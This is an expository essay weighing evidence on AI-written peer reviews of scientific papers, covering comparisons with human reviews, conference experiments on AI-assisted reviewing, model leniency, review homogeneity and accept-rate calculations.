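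King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI comments in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once using the manuscript and the service's guidelines, and once using a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews beat the human reviews on every measure they built, cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

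According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, given ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. That fits 26 of 30 judgments, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95% even if all 30 were independent. This is good evidence that people prefer the AI reviews too, though it is less precise than the headline suggests. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, agrees that the AI reviews are better on basically every metric but thinks the paper overclaims and does not substantiate its headline.

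King and Worthington didn't test the accept decision either. The service tells its human reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard, and asks them to help the author revise. The AI received the same guidelines in one of its two conditions. A reviewer could win this comparison and still recommend accepting every paper. King and Worthington consider it most realistic for some journals to drop routine human reviews and have the editor read the paper, an AI review and the author's response. The editor would still decide, so the proposal depends mainly on the AI's comments. If the AI review also included a recommendation, the proposal would need a baseline acceptance rate.

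Two further results point the same way:

- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review as equal to or better than the best human one on 48.6% of papers. It raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms were wrong.
- GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news article, describes a preprint in which 15 models looked for planted errors in medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of them, while human reviewers in a 2008 study had found 27%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a model doesn't stop looking. A person may stop at the first error serious enough to justify rejection.

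Shah's point also explains why a reviewer's detection rate may not reflect the accuracy of its verdicts. A person who stops after finding one fatal flaw has a poor detection rate but still reaches the right decision. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, has completely separated finding flaws from deciding on acceptance. In its 2026 experiment, authors see the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in the decision.

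### When reviewers use AI themselves

A model's leniency can also affect decisions when human reviewers ask it for help. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a detection tool to identify AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024. These reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper. The study also paired papers that matched on topic and on all but one of their review scores, where the remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with the AI-assisted review, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers.

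The 0.14-point difference is far smaller than the gaps of one to three points or more that many models show when they set the rating alone. Most of these reviewers presumably chose their own scores and used the model for something else. The model may also have had no effect on the scores. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous, or less sure of themselves, than those who don't, and matching papers can't remove differences between reviewers.

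*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, on papers whose authors had agreed to limited AI use. The organizers randomly switched 1,686 of these papers to a policy that banned reviewers from using LLMs and left 15,191 under a permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Mean scores were 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, where reviews were about 7% longer. In a second experiment, the organizers randomly assigned reviewers to the two policies, and 940 papers received reviews from both groups. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points.

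The two studies might differ for several reasons. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. A reviewer who follows those rules never sees the model's verdict, so the model's leniency can't affect the score. But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Both kinds of noncompliance make it harder to compare the policies. Kim and colleagues argue that noncompliance alone can't explain the null result, because the policy did change behaviour. A detection tool labelled 59% of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the others.

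The permissive policy increased the share of reviews with AI involvement by about 22 percentage points. If each such review scored 0.14 points higher, a paper's mean score would rise by only 0.03. The ICML figures put the effect on the mean between about −0.02 and +0.05, which is consistent with both that rise and no change. With 3.8 reviews per paper, the policy added about 0.8 AI-involved reviews, which should have raised acceptance by roughly 2.6 percentage points if the ICLR estimate of 3.1 points applied to each. The ICML data allow a rise of at most about 1.7 points, but the two studies don't contradict each other because the ICLR estimate has an interval of about 0.4 to 5.8 points.

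The ICML result is reassuring about a policy of limited assistance. It provides no evidence about a conference that lets a model set the scores, because neither policy allowed that.

### The case against deployment, and the state of human review

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. They find that current systems fail both conditions.

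Baumann and colleagues measured how similar the text of different reviews was, with 1 meaning identical. Human reviews of the same paper scored 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. Phrases also recurred in AI reviews of different papers. One stock question appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the reviews at ICLR. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using a single fixed prompt made the AI reviews more alike, and reviews with similar language can still make different points. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference was much smaller, with similarity across papers of 0.486 for AI reviews and 0.467 for the others.

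Automatically rewriting papers raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, mostly by changing their style. Like a prompt injection, this changes few of a lenient reviewer's verdicts because it already accepts most papers, but the risk from such gaming grows if a venue raises its acceptance threshold.

Even a system that met both conditions would need further evaluation. Baumann and colleagues want venues to test it against manipulation, show that it finds errors without too many false alarms, and publish its prompts and model versions. Measuring its false-accept rate on the venue's own rejected papers would also help.

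Human review is unreliable too, and it is overloaded. The NeurIPS experiments showed how often committees disagree, and submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. But Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors come from many people and partly cancel out, whereas one model's errors affect every paper it reviews.

On 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.71. Part of that gap comes from the number of scores averaged. Papers had nearly four reviews each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so most of these papers must have had more human scores than AI ones. Among papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores, a gap less than half as large.

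The table below uses Bayes' rule to test the reply more strictly, assuming a 30% prior chance that a paper is good. The committee in the table is one of the two at NeurIPS 2021, and the other serves as the reference. AIPR is the platform that Georgantas developed and tested on ICLR 2026 papers, and the table uses a cutoff of 70 out of 100 for it.

| Reviewer | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Chance after acceptance | Chance after rejection |
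|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Strict model | 20% | 6% | 60% | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2021 committee | 48% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| AIPR, cutoff of 70 | 67% | 21% | 58% | 15% |

Human reviewers are unreliable, but they select good papers better than the lenient model does. A committee that misses half of the good papers still doubles the chance that an accepted paper is good, while the lenient model raises it by one percentage point. The lenient model would also do little to relieve the overload. If the venue let it reject papers before any human read them, human reviewers would have 8.5% fewer papers, a small reduction when submissions have nearly quadrupled.

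AIPR supports the reply much better, since its verdicts would be about as useful as a committee's. The comparison may make AIPR look better than it is, because its developer ran the test and nobody has checked the cutoff of 70 on new papers. Still, it suggests that a blanket objection to AI verdicts goes too far, and that a venue should ask for these two rates before believing either side.

Even if the rates were equal, the objection about shared errors would remain. A committee with a low opinion of learning theory harms the papers it reviews, but their authors may have better luck at the next conference. The four models that Qin and colleagues tested were all relatively harsh on learning theory. If every venue used models like these, those authors would face the same bias wherever they submitted.
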